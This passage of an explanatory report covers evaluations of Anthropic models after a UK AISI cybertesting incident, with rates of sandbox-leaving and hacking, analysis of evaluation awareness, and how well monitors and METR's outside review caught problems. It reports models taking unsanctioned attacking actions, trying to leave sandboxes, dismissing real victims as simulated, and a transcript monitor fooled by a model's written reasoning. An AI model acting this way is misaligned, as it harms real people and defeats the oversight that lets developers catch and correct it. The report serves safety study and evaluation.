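| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox have clearly become rarer. Progress is less clear in the hacking exercise, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Much of the apparent improvement comes from the comparison with Mythos 5, which did unusually badly, and a third of runs is still a lot.

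In October, Anthropic and UK AISI each published an analysis of the institute's cybertesting incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs included unsanctioned actions. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models were much less aggressive. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may partly explain this. UK AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

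A model that recognises a simulation could behave well because it thinks examiners are watching, or see no harm in attacking because it thinks its victims are fictional. Mythos 5 usually justified its attacks by the second reasoning. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after stating that the environment was simulated. They reached this conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, and attacked less often even when they reached it. Judging by what the models wrote, recognising the simulation made them behave worse. UK AISI's doubt remains, because a model may recognise an evaluation without writing that it has.

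If Mythos 5.1's true rate were 82%, the same as Mythos 5's, and it behaved perfectly whenever it privately recognised a test, it would have to recognise about 60% of the tests (1 − 33/82) to bring the observed rate down to 33%. Anthropic's internal readings linked awareness to a choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's audit transcripts. If that share applied here, the true rate would be about 51%, still well below 82%. The audits used different scenarios, so this is only an indication, but it suggests some real improvement, though how much is uncertain.

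Anthropic is also cautious in its own September assessment. It notes that a model is correct if it concludes during these tests that it is in a simulation, and that the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. The two organisations seem to differ more in emphasis than in what they think the evidence proves.

There is closer agreement that a stated belief in a simulation doesn't excuse the behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes UK AISI's experiments with replicas of its original test. Mythos 5 often gave reasons that didn't hold up for claiming that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar faults, though less strongly. The researchers recommend that evaluators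 treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it thinks nothing is real.

A more direct test would be to suppress the newer models' recognition of evaluations, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and run the exercise again. Here, access to internals could settle a question that more transcripts might not. A black-box alternative is to make the exercise harder to recognise. UK AISI has built a test set-up, based on the open-source auditing tool Petri, that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models consider the possibility of a test much less often in this set-up than in Petri itself.

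### Monitors that run while a model works

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Monitors serve the same purpose in ordinary use. They can stop an action and show developers a fault to correct, but they don't correct the model themselves.

Anthropic replayed three of the incidents through its monitors. The classifiers that block hacking in its public models would have stopped all three. Probe scores based only on the models' actions flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript. The incidents were easy to detect because the models were openly hacking. Anthropic can't leave these classifiers on during a hacking test because they would block the behaviour being tested.

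The classifier that checks the coding agent's actions would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise. Newer monitors, built to halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, reliably caught the behaviour.

A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the rate rose to about 50%. Reading the chain of thought had helped OpenAI's monitor catch cheating, but it can also mislead a monitor that accepts the reasoning as true. Hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, however, since the transcript monitor caught the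 internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it.

Internal readings might help where a model's written reasoning misleads. An alarm set to go off whenever an NLA described the environment as real while the model called it simulated would have gone off 44 times during Mythos 5's run. Whether such an alarm is useful depends on how often it would go off during innocent work, which Anthropic's assessment doesn't report.

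Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### An outside review of Anthropic's evidence

In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

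METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This judgement concerns the noticing and checking parts of correction, because a developer can repair every fault it finds and still not know how many it has missed.

The review also provides rare evidence that published cases can be unrepresentative. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Since September, METR has also had an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four hacking incidents. It has access to transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred and to employees, whom Anthropic permits to share confidential information.
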